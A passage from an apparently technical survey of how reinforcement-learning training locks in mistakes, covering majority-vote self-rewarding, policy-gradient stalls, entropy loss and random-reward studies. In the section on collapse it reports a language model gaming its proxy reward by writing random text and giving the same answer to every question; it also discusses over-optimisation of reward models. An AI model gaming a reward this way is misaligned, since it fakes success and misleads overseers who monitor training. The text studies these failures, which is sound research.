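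Their geometric explanation is that the learner at first has room to improve in many ways at once, and almost any step that raises a reasonable proxy also raises the true reward. Eventually it reaches a limit on what it can do, and it can then raise the proxy further only by moving along that limit, which may mean giving up true reward. For example, someone writing an answer of at most 200 words can at first make it both more accurate and more polished, but once they have used all 200 words, adding polish may mean cutting facts.

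Most of this work takes the proxy as given. Aouad and colleagues point out that it seldom examines how much optimisation a particular amount of preference data can support, which a developer would need to know before deciding when to stop.

### A small test set as a frozen proxy

A fixed set of test questions becomes a frozen proxy when a program keeps whatever scores best on it. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving school mathematics problems. In each round, the model saw its current instructions and some of its failures and wrote four new versions. The best of the four replaced the current version if it scored higher on the fixed questions. Hu and Tang also measured performance on another 600 questions that were not used for selection.

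With 16 fixed questions, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those questions than on the independent ones. With 256, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

Most rewrites after the first were harmful, and only 4% to 39%, depending on the setting, were real improvements. Random measurement error causes the program to accept some of the harmful ones. If a rewrite lowers true accuracy by one standard deviation of that error, it will still look like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases, the program logs an average gain of about half a standard deviation even though the model has gotten worse.

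Hu and Tang suggest that instructions that won partly by luck can also become hard to replace, which they call lock-in. The instructions keep their inflated score for as long as the program reuses the same questions, so a slightly better version may fail to beat them. This would fit the earlier definition of lock-in, but Hu and Tang did not isolate the mechanism. In the one setting where they drew new questions every round, the final result was no better, though they did only three runs. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite also didn't beat greedy acceptance over whole runs.

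### Rewards from a model's own majority vote

Some training methods use no outside judgement and take the reward from the model's own answers. For a mathematics question with no answer key, the procedure is:

1. Sample many answers from the current model.
2. Extract the final result from each and count how often each result occurs.
3. Treat the commonest result as correct, giving a reward of 1 to every answer that reached it and 0 to the others.
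4. Update the model to make the rewarded answers more likely, then repeat with the updated model.

The idea relies on the observation that a result a model reaches repeatedly is more often right than one it reaches once. But a model can also make the same mistake repeatedly.

Suppose the right result is 12, but the model gives 15 in 40% of its answers, 12 in 35%, and other results in the rest, so 15 wins the vote. If each update multiplies the odds of the rewarded result by 1.5, the share of 15 rises over three updates from 40% to 50%, 60% and then 69%, while the share of 12 falls from 35% to 18%. With 64 sampled answers, 12 would have won the first vote about 30% of the time. After one update toward 15, 12 would win about 2% of the time, and after two, less than once in a thousand. The earlier updates produced the larger majority for 15, so it is not stronger evidence that 15 is right.

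More trials don't help here, unlike with the neglected slot machine. The model keeps producing 12 for some time, but every 12 earns a reward of 0 because only the vote determines the reward. Eventually all the sampled answers agree and earn the same reward. That leaves nothing to reinforce, so learning on that question stops, whether the answer is right or wrong.

#### Gains from voting

Despite this, majority voting has produced large improvements. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL* (short for test-time reinforcement learning), applied it to the unlabelled questions of four benchmarks and then measured accuracy on the same questions. AIME and AMC are American school mathematics competitions, MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. Percentages of correct answers before and after training include:

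| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8 → 0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 | not given |

Training on one benchmark also improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the others, so the gains were not confined to the practised questions.

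One of their results is direct evidence that a wrong majority need not be permanent. On AMC, the average accuracy of a smaller Qwen model after training was more than 20 points higher than the accuracy of its majority votes before training. This is possible only if the model learned to answer some questions correctly where its first majority was wrong. It could do so probably because the model uses the same parameters for every question, so what it learns from questions where the vote is right can sometimes outweigh a wrong reward on others.

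Zuo and colleagues offer a further explanation, which they call a "lucky hit". On AIME, the first votes were right on only 37% of questions, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The model's mistakes were so scattered that its most common result made up only 16.6% of its answers. Suppose that, out of 100 answers, 17 share one wrong result, 5 are right, and 78 have other wrong results. The vote rewards the 17 and gives the rest 0, so 78 of the 100 rewards match those from an answer key.

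That way of counting makes the method look better than it is. All 17 positive rewards go to the same wrong answer, and the 5 right answers get the same 0 as the other wrong ones, so training on this question still pushes the model toward a wrong result. The share of correct rewards also falls as the answers converge on that result. Once 90 of the 100 answers share it, at least 90 rewards are wrong.

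The method also improved accuracy less when the model had less relevant knowledge. When Zuo and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest.

#### Collapse

Longer training on a larger set of questions can make accuracy collapse. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used majority votes of 32 answers to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems, and tested it on competition problems outside those sets. When trained on MATH or older AIME problems, the model at its best did about as well as one trained with the true answers. When trained on DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, it improved for 400 to 600 steps and reached 75% of the final performance of training with true answers, but then its accuracy collapsed.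 Accuracy also collapsed when training on MATH continued for more than two passes through the data.

The proxy reward jumped just as accuracy fell. The model had begun to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Under the voting rule, a model that answers 42 to every question receives the maximum reward because its votes are always unanimous.

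A wrong majority on one question is close to lock-in, whereas this collapse is over-optimisation.

Shafayat and colleagues froze the proxy by taking majority votes from the original model once and storing the results as labels. Training on these labels was much more stable than training on live votes, and performance was about as good. In the earlier example, frozen labels would always reward 15. But they would also keep rewarding correct answers wherever the original majority was right, so the model could no longer get a high reward by giving the same answer to every question.

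Zuo and colleagues take the opposite view and credit live voting for much of their success, since the votes improve as the model does. The size of the training set may explain the disagreement. Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse either when they trained on AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions. They conjecture that the model soon settles on an answer to each of so few questions and stops learning, whereas training on thousands of new questions keeps pushing it towards a shortcut.

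Two other remedies worked in their experiments. One was to stop training when accuracy began to fall on a small set of problems with known answers; 1% of DAPO was enough. The other was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which prevented the collapse through three passes over the data. They could pick that third without true answers, by measuring how often the model's answers to the same problem agreed.

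#### Better votes or outside evidence

Later work has mostly tried to refine majority voting, which produces the same kind of label from a vote of 33 to 31 as from one of 64 to 0. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises it for ignoring this difference. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding a result only when agreement is strong, and adds negative labels for other answers. In the example of 15 against 12, such a rule would withhold the reward from 15, but it would not help if the model gave the wrong result 90% of the time.

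Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two problems with majority voting. The first is chance, since a vote of 64 answers may differ from the result of an unlimited number. The second is bias, where the model's most common answer is wrong however many answers it gives. They argue that nobody can generally detect this bias without outside supervision, so they try only to limit the damage from chance. Their method makes smaller changes to the model where the vote is unreliable. It matched or beat the best earlier voting method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark.

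Reducing the bias requires information that the model's votes don't contain. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which a popular false answer earns reward and gains votes each round. It uses an external tool to check the consensus. *Co-rewarding* (2025) instead separates the reward from the current policy and compares more than one view of the data, so that the model can't raise its reward just by agreeing with itself. This addresses collapse but would not correct a mistake that appears in every view.

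Without an outside check, developers may not notice a failure. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of such methods, warns that several kinds of failure can stay hidden while the internal reward rises. For example, anyone who watched only the votes during the collapse on DAPO would have thought that training was succeeding.

### Judges who learn from the model

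Human judges are an outside check only if their opinions don't come from the model. When the proxy overrates an answer, retraining lowers the score because people see the answer and dislike it. But if they have used the model for months and come to share its mistakes, they will approve the answer, and the retrained proxy will keep the error.

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) studied a feedback loop of this kind, in which language models learn opinions from people, repeat them to people, and then learn from those people again. They use "lock-in" to mean that a belief becomes irreversibly entrenched in a whole population, a broader meaning than a learner's wrong ranking of its options.

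Their mathematical model has *N* − 1 people and one AI system, all estimating the same unknown number. The people keep taking their own noisy measurements and combine their estimates with the AI's, while the AI forms its estimate by combining theirs. Everybody treats the estimates they receive as independent evidence, although the AI's estimate already includes the people's earlier ones. People therefore count their own measurements twice and become too confident, and the AI passes that extra confidence back to them.

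Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. Qiu and colleagues proved that the group settles on a false value with probability 1 if

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1 \lambda_2 > 1$$

and reaches the true value with probability 1 otherwise.

Each trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies the weight of old evidence by the product on the left. If the product is 0.9, a measurement keeps only about 0.5% of its weight after 50 trips, and newer evidence outweighs it. If the product is 1.1, a measurement counts for 1.1 times its proper weight after one trip and about 117 times after 50. Later measurements gain weight at the same rate but have made fewer trips, so the earliest ones always weigh more and their random errors never average out. Unlike the slot-machine learner, these people keep receiving evidence that would correct them, but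 the old evidence outweighs it.

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 in both directions are enough for lock-in, which Qiu and colleagues call a relatively weak condition. How weak it is depends on whether the AI gives each person the same weight regardless of group size. If the AI averaged their beliefs, λ₁ would be 1/(*N* − 1), the product would equal λ₂, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to shrink as groups grow, and that fact-checking and the AI's own sources of knowledge also work against lock-in.

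They then simulated the loop in ordinary language. GPT-4.1-nano played 100 people with opinions taken from Reddit debates, on topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model also played an authority that summarised all 100 opinions and reported back. On all four topics, opinions became less varied and ended near one extreme of the scale. This illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence about real people. The instructions told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, they received no new facts, and one language model wrote every part, so some of the agreement may reflect that model's own habits.

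Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a year of conversations between about 167,000 users and versions of ChatGPT. They extracted the concepts related to morality, politics or religion from users' messages and measured how varied these were. They reasoned that if the loop exists, variety should fall over time, and the fall should speed up whenever a new version trained on newer human data replaces an old one.

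Variety fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The evidence from version changes was more consistent. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three dates with enough data, although results on other measures were mixed for one of those dates. A separate analysis followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for user identity. All six of its estimates pointed to less variety after an update, but only two were statistically significant, and the estimate for the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

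Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why variety dropped at those dates. A new version might attract different tasks or handle some requests better, so users would write about different things without having changed their minds. The messages record what people asked a chatbot, which may differ from what they believe. Less variety could also mean that people had converged on something true, and one year of data can't show that a change is irreversible. The researchers propose randomised trials to test whether the loop itself causes the drop. For example, a browser extension could alter a chatbot's replies for some users but not others.

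## How policy-gradient training settles on what it already does

Reinforcement learning usually trains language models with a *policy gradient* method, which samples answers at random according to the model's current probabilities, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Because it samples at random, the method isn't strictly greedy. But training keeps changing the probabilities it samples from, and an answer that is already common gets more chances to become even more likely.

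### Early draws from an urn

An urn model named after the mathematician George Pólya shows this feedback without any rewards. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour.

If the first ball is red, the urn holds two red balls and one black, so the next draw is red with probability 2/3. The chance of two reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance of two blacks is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. The undergraduate textbook *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) proves that every possible number of red balls is equally likely after any number of draws.

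According to *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, the share of red balls in any single run eventually settles at a random value, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The first few draws largely decide that value. If the first three balls are all red, red has a 15/16 chance of being the majority colour in the long run, even though it got ahead only by luck. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, one more draw changes the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

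The ordinary urn never stops producing both colours, but stronger feedback can end that. Suppose the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the square of its number of balls, so that two reds and one black give odds of 4 to 1 for red. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) describes a general result that covers this case and implies that, from some point on, every draw has the same colour. In 27% of runs every draw is red, and in another 27% every draw is black.

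### How an answer's probability changes

Policy-gradient training adds rewards to this feedback. A language model assigns each possible answer *y* a number called a *logit*, written θ<sub>*y*</sub> here, and the softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{e^{\theta_y}}{\sum_z e^{\theta_z}}$$

Raising one answer's logit makes it more likely and all the others less likely. (A real model builds its answers word by word from shared parameters, but the simple version with one logit per answer is easier to follow.) Let *V* be the policy's average reward. The quickest way to increase *V* is to change each logit at the rate

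$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

The bracket is the answer's *advantage*, the amount by which its reward *r*(*y*) exceeds the average. The factor in front is the answer's current probability, so a rare answer's logit barely moves, however good the answer is. The same factor remains when a program calculates the exact average effect over all answers, so the logit's slow movement isn't only due to rare answers seldom appearing in samples.

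The probabilities of two equally good answers can therefore diverge. If both answers earn a reward of 1 when the average is 0, and their probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2, their logits rise at rates of 0.3 and 0.2, so the more likely answer gains a larger lead. In *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) call the update "self-reinforcing" for this reason. They show that, under the average update, one of the tied answers eventually receives nearly all the probability.

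### A common mediocre answer against a rare excellent one

The same thing can happen when the commoner answer is worse. Suppose a model has three possible answers to a question:

| Answer | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Rate of change of logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.01 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| Mediocre | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| Bad | 0.39 | −1 | −1.1 | −0.429 |

The average reward is 0.10. The excellent answer has the largest advantage, but the mediocre answer's logit rises 47 times faster because the model gives that answer 60 times as often. The excellent answer even becomes less likely at first, because the three probabilities must sum to 1 and the mediocre answer is taking up more of the total.

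If training follows the equation exactly, the mediocre answer passes 90% within four units of time, while the excellent answer falls from 1% to a low of about 0.03%. (With a learning rate of 0.01, one unit is about 100 training steps.) By then the bad answer has almost gone and the average reward is close to 0.8, so the excellent answer has an advantage of only 0.2, and its logit rises at a rate of 0.2 × 0.0003 = 0.00006. The excellent answer takes about 17,000 units of time to reach a probability of one half.

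If the proxy reward wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the same as the bad one, the excellent answer is the only one above average. Its probability reaches one half after about 36 units, hundreds of times faster than with the correct reward.

### Reward errors that harm, and errors that help

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) studies this effect and uses it to classify reward errors by how they affect training. Its analysis assumes one prompt, a finite set of answers, and exact gradients rather than estimates from random samples. Each answer has a feature vector, and training on one answer also changes the logits of others with similar features. The equation above is the special case in which the answers' features do not overlap.

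Some scoring errors do little damage. If the reward model gives a bad answer −0.5 when it deserves −1, the answer is still below average and still loses probability. But scoring an answer below average does more damage when it deserves the top score, because this pushes the policy away from the best answer.

Reward errors on very unlikely answers also make little difference, at least for a while. Shang and colleagues proved that two policies trained on rewards that differ only for such answers stay close for a given period. The guarantee weakens quickly with time. When the rewards differ by 1, it keeps the policies within one percentage point of each other for one unit of training only if the affected answers start with a total probability below about one in a million. For two units, that probability must be below about one in 20 billion.

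A familiar harmful error is giving a bad answer a high proxy reward, which leads to over-optimisation. Shang and colleagues identify a less obvious one: a bad answer with a middling proxy reward can delay training even if the best answer still scores higher, because the policy first moves to the bad answer and stalls there. In the fast-then-slow example above, if the second answer's true reward is −1 and the proxy gives it 0.8, the policy produces a bad answer for most of those 17,000 units.

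The beneficial error is the reverse, a low proxy reward for a mediocre answer that starts out more likely than the best one.

#### The theorem on stalling

Let *p* be the best answer's initial probability. The theorem shows that training with the true reward takes time at least proportional to *p*<sup>−14/13</sup> to bring the average true reward close to the maximum. Training with a proxy that gives the mediocre answer the lowest score and is otherwise correct takes time at most proportional to 1/*p* to do the same. The difference between these times, and so the length of the stall, grows without limit as *p* approaches zero.

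In the proof, the probability of the best answer keeps falling until the policy is almost certain to give the mediocre answer. By then the gradient has nearly vanished, so every change is slow.

The theorem shows that a stall can be arbitrarily long, but it is much less informative about how long a typical stall is. The two exponents are so close that the ratio of the two bounds rises tenfold only when *p* falls by a factor of 10¹³. The theorem's conditions are also narrow. For rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the best answer must start with a probability below roughly one in a million, and the bad answers must together have between 4% and 8% of the probability. The worked example breaks both conditions and stalls anyway, which suggests that they matter more for the proof than for the stall itself. Shang and colleagues also simulated policies with these three rewards, and the stalls lengthened as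 the best answer became rarer. They saw similar trends with sampled gradients.

At the start of training, rewards vary more under the true reward than under the helpful proxy. Low initial variance, which earlier research had linked to slow training, therefore doesn't explain this case. The variance under the true reward collapses later, when the policy produces almost nothing but the mediocre answer.

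Rewarding a mediocre answer can help or hinder learning an excellent one, depending on how similar the two are. If their features point in opposing directions, reinforcing the mediocre answer makes the excellent one less likely, and the policy may never reach it. If the two are alike, as an almost complete proof and a complete one might be, training on the mediocre answer can help the excellent one. When they are extremely similar, the mediocre answer may need a decent reward for training to reach the excellent one. A developer would therefore have to know a lot about a model before deliberately giving its mediocre answers low scores.

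#### Testing reward models

Developers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of test examples in which it scores the preferred answer highest. Shang and colleagues proposed a version that ignores a wrong ranking when all the worse answers score below the policy's current average, since those answers shouldn't gain probability anyway.

They trained four language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, against each of 13 reward models, and used a separate reward model to stand in for the true reward. They checked which measure better predicted how much this stand-in reward improved. The new measure usually did better, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable answers didn't consistently help. The theory thus explains only a little of why one reward model trains a better policy than another.

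#### Partial credit

A second set of experiments tests the stall more directly. Shang and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B prompts with two added instructions, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward scheme gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. They trained the model with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt.

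Suppose a prompt gives two instructions, and a model follows the first 80% of the time and the second 5% of the time, independently. It then follows only the first in 76% of answers and both in 4%. If following one instruction earns 0.5 and following both earns 1, the average reward is 0.425. Answers that follow only the first instruction therefore have an advantage of 0.075, and answers that follow both have an advantage of 0.575. If each type of answer counts as one option, the logit for following only the first rises at 0.76 × 0.075 = 0.057, while the logit for following both rises at 0.04 × 0.575 = 0.023. Without partial credit, following only one instruction earns 0, which is below average, so only the logit for following both rises.

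In the experiments, when one instruction was much easier at the start, partial credit could leave the model following only that one, while all-or-nothing rewards could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy at first, both schemes tended to work. This agrees with the arithmetic. If the model follows each instruction 40% of the time, partial credit would raise the logit of fully correct answers four times as fast as that of answers following only the first instruction.

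In some cases with very unequal starting points, however, the model quickly learned both instructions with partial credit, even where all-or-nothing rewards failed. Shang and colleagues also cite work in which the model gave almost no fully correct answers at the start. Training there went better with partial credit first and all-or-nothing rewards later, since a model that never produces a correct answer never earns the all-or-nothing reward.

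Their theory leaves out conversations with several turns, rewards for individual steps, and the effect that training on one prompt has on others.

### The loss of variety

If policy-gradient training concentrates on common answers, it should make a language model's outputs less varied. Researchers measure this variety with *entropy*, written *H*, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) and zero when it is certain of one. The quantity *e<sup>H</sup>* is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between, so it is 4 for four equally likely tokens and 1 when the model is certain.

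Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy dropped sharply early in training unless developers intervened. In runs on eleven models from four families, Cui and colleagues saw 73% of the entropy disappear in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training. Those steps also brought 76% of the eventual improvement in performance. The relationship between performance *R* and entropy was close to

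$$R = -a e^{H} + b$$

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the runs. When entropy reaches zero, performance reaches a ceiling of *b* − *a*, and the model has no variety left to exchange for further gains.

Their explanation matches the softmax update. Reinforcing a token that is already likely narrows the distribution, while reinforcing a rare one widens it. The update changes the probabilities of likely tokens more, so the distribution usually narrows.

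Variety can also fall because a model has learned correctly. A model that has learned that 7 × 8 is 56 should stop producing other answers, so its entropy falls as its accuracy rises. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy* (2025) attributes part of the decline to this kind of learning, in which training with true rewards suppresses incorrect reasoning. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) instead finds that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause. It also links the decline to poor calibration, meaning that a model's confidence matches its accuracy less well.

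A better test is to preserve variety and see whether performance improves. Cui and colleagues did this by limiting updates on the tokens that reduced entropy most. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the project page for their work, reports that the better of their two methods raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter model, and from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter one. On the AIME 2025 competition, the larger model's score rose from 16.2% to 30.8%. Ordinary training had evidently abandoned at least some options worth keeping.

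Later work complicates this result. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) argues that Cui and colleagues make an unreasonable assumption when they estimate changes in entropy, and that their method may restrict tokens that are useful for exploration. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several training methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and finds no consistent link between higher entropy and better results. One method drove entropy almost to zero early on, yet the larger model still solved 71% of MATH-500. On the larger model, one of the two methods by Cui and colleagues had the best average result, while the other's MATH-500 accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. The model had begun to write until it reached its length limit, so nearly every answer failed and earned the same reward, which left little signal for training.

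### Random rewards

A reward assigned by coin toss contains no information, so if training on it changes a model in a consistent direction, the direction must come from the model or the training method. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tried this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, among other models. Shao and colleagues reported these gains on MATH-500:

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
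|---|---|
| True answers | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 |
| Deliberately incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Correct format only | 13.8 |

The table also casts doubt on how much majority voting contributed to the large gains that Zuo and colleagues found with the same model. The votes may carry information, but rewards assigned by coin toss produced most of the improvement on this benchmark.

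Shao and colleagues attribute the random-reward result to *clipping*, a safeguard in GRPO that limits how much one batch of answers can change a token's probability. The limit is proportional to the token's current probability. With a typical setting of 20%, a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the limit applies, whereas a token at 0.9 can reach 1 without hitting its limit of 1.08. Without clipping, random rewards would push each answer up as often as down, but clipping tips the balance towards what the model already does often. For example, Qwen already often reasoned in the style of computer code, which happens to help with mathematics.

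Each part of this account has met objections. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several papers with official or standardised evaluations and concluded that many, including this one, had understated them. Graphcore's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the dispute, gives the reported starting score as 49.4% and the corrected one as 64.3%. If the final scores are right, the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21.4 points to about 6.5, and the gain from true rewards from 29.1 to about 14. Part of the original improvement would then just be the model learning to answer in the expected format.

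*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty rewards, adds that the gains mostly disappeared on the newer AIME 2025, and that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. It describes two rival explanations. One is that Qwen had already seen the test questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly when shown the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model, and on a clean benchmark only correct rewards gave stable gains. The other is that strong models from any family can benefit from random rewards, and that the bias from clipping is too small to matter.

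Research on the models' internals hasn't settled the question either. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that the training activates stored answers in Qwen at the expense of general reasoning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) holds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes entropy. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that training an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens gave sharply different results depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. It argues that random rewards can only strengthen behaviour that the starting model can already produce from the prompt.

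Despite these disagreements, the studies mostly find that the effect of an uninformative reward depends on the starting model. This supports the idea that training can amplify existing habits, including bad ones. It is weaker evidence that mistakes become permanent, because a random reward, unlike a working one, does not favour better answers.

### Guarantees in the limit

Simple policy-gradient learners eventually find the better option when the rewards favour it. Mei and colleagues proved this for a finite number of options, each with its own logit and a different average reward. The learner samples one option at a time, observes a noisy reward, and updates with a small, constant learning rate. With probability 1, its chance of choosing the best option approaches 1. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the result to any constant learning rate.

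The proof is by contradiction. If the learner settled on an inferior option, the average reward would approach that option's reward, so every better option would have a positive advantage and its logit would rise on average. This helps only if the learner keeps trying the better options. Mei and colleagues show that it does, because no option's probability can shrink faster than in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of steps. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit, so the learner tries each option infinitely often. If the probability could fall like 1/*t*², the sum would converge to about 1.64, and the learner might try an option only once or twice.

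But "infinitely often" can still mean very rarely. An option whose probability at step *t* is exactly 1/*t* comes up about 14 times in the first million steps and only about seven more times in the next 999 million. A guarantee about the limit sets no deadline for progress, so it allows arbitrarily long stalls.

Mei and colleagues also bound the speed. After *t* steps, the expected shortfall from the best reward is at most *C*/*t*, where

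$$C = \frac{80\,K^{3/2} R^3}{\Delta^2\, \mathbb{E}[c^2]}$$

*K* is the number of options, *R* the largest possible size of a reward, and Δ the smallest difference between two options' average rewards. The most important term is *c*, the lowest probability that the best option ever reaches. In the three-answer example, *c* is about 0.0003, which makes *C* about 10¹¹, so the bound guarantees a shortfall below 0.1 only after about 10¹² steps. With the theorem's learning rate, the real process would take roughly 90 million steps, which is far fewer but still a lot for a choice among three answers. Shang and colleagues point out that attraction to mediocre answers can make *c* arbitrarily small.

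A second theorem by Mei and colleagues confirms that the delay is real and not just a weakness of the first bound. For some problems, the expected shortfall stays at least 90% of the gap between the two best options for a time inversely proportional to the best option's initial probability. In their simulations with ten options, the best one started with a probability of 3% or 2%, and the policy eventually settled on it after long plateaus.

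The guarantee also depends on the exact update, and some learners that choose at random can still lock in a mistake. Mei and colleagues cite proofs that natural policy gradient, a more aggressive variant, can settle permanently on an inferior option if it has no baseline. A learner that applies the softmax formula to each option's average payoff can keep losing reward at a steady rate forever if it concentrates its choices too quickly.

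Unlike in the proved case, a language model's answers share parameters. With a frozen proxy, even a perfect guarantee would lead only to the answer that the proxy ranks highest. Training also ends long before any limit. If an excellent answer has a probability of one in 10,000 and each pass over the data samples 64 answers to the question, a single pass has a 0.6% chance of producing it. After 100 passes, the chance that the model has never produced it is still more than half, even if its probability hasn't fallen.

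## What negative rewards change

A learner that gets stuck on a mediocre option keeps earning reward there, so one suggested remedy is to make rewards negative. If taking an option makes the learner less likely to repeat it, the learner should eventually try something else.

People use "negative reward" to mean several changes. A developer can subtract the same constant from every reward. A training method can subtract a baseline, so that options scoring below it become less likely. Or a checker can score wrong answers below zero. Each change can help, do nothing, or cause harm, depending on the conditions.

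### Estimates that start too high

Take the two slot machines that pay 1 with probability 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose the learner starts both estimates at 0 and, after each play, moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the payoff:

$$\text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + 0.1 \times (\text{payoff} - \text{old estimate})$$

The learner tries each machine once. The better machine returns 0, so its estimate stays at 0, while the worse one returns 1, which raises its estimate to 0.1. Each later 0 from the worse machine multiplies its estimate by 0.9, which never brings it down to 0, so the learner never goes back to the better machine.

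If we subtract 1 from every payoff, a success gives 0 and a failure gives −1. With the same luck, the better machine's estimate drops to −0.1 and the worse machine's stays at 0. The learner plays the worse machine, which soon returns −1 twice in a row. Its estimate falls to −0.1 and then to −0.19, and the learner goes back to the better machine.

The constant matters because both estimates start at 0, which was the lowest possible payoff before the subtraction and is the highest after it. Leaving the payoffs alone and starting both estimates at 1 would have the same effect. Researchers call such starting points *optimistic*. In this example, optimistic starting points rule out lock-in completely. A neglected machine's estimate is always above −1, and if the other machine sometimes fails, it will eventually have a run of failures long enough to bring its estimate below the neglected machine's.

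This result depends on the learner moving its estimates only part of the way toward each new payoff. If it uses plain averages instead, the first payoff replaces the starting estimate entirely, so an optimistic starting estimate guarantees only that each option is tried once. The example is then the original one shifted down by 1, with the same 0.01 chance of failure.

A compromise is to count the starting estimate as one imaginary payoff of 0. After one failure, the better machine's average is −1/2. The worse machine's average approaches −0.9, so the learner will return to the better one. Lock-in now requires at least ten failures from the better machine, which has a chance of about one in ten billion. But if the machines succeed 55% and 45% of the time, two failures can cause lock-in. They lower the better machine's average to −0.67, while the other machine's average approaches −0.55 and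 may never fall that low. The better machine fails on both of its first two plays 20% of the time.

Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, applied the same idea to neural networks that estimate the total future reward from each action. In these tasks, a reward one step later counts for γ (gamma) times as much. If the task never ends, adding a constant *b* to every reward therefore adds

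$$b + \gamma b + \gamma^2 b + \dots = \frac{b}{1-\gamma}$$

to every correct estimate. With γ = 0.99 and *b* = −0.5, the correct estimates all fall by 50. Their ranking doesn't change, but a network whose estimates start near 0 now starts about 50 points higher relative to the correct ones. Its estimates fall for the actions it tries, so greedy choice turns to the actions it hasn't tried.

Adding a positive constant to every reward has the opposite effect, because untried actions start out looking worse than they are. That can be useful when a program learns from a fixed data set and can't test its guesses. In Sun and colleagues' experiments with such data sets, a positive constant improved performance and a negative one reduced it.

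When the program could explore for itself, subtracting 0.5 from every reward improved a standard learning algorithm on five exploration tasks, with ten runs of each method. Adding a bonus for unfamiliar situations made the same algorithm worse, but the bonus helped once the researchers shifted it below zero. A program earns a novelty bonus only after it has tried something new, whereas a high starting estimate makes it more likely to try it.

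Sun and colleagues concede that they have no theory of how large the constant should be. Optimism may also help less in a neural network than in a table of separate estimates. When the network lowers its estimate for an action it has tried, it may also lower its estimates for similar untried actions, which can then lose their advantage before they are tried.

### Rewards below a baseline

A policy-gradient learner doesn't need to estimate the value of individual options, so there may be no starting estimates to raise. It draws an option, observes the reward *r*, and changes the option's logit in proportion to *r* − *b*, where *b* is the baseline. If the method has no baseline, subtracting a constant from every reward is equivalent to adding one.

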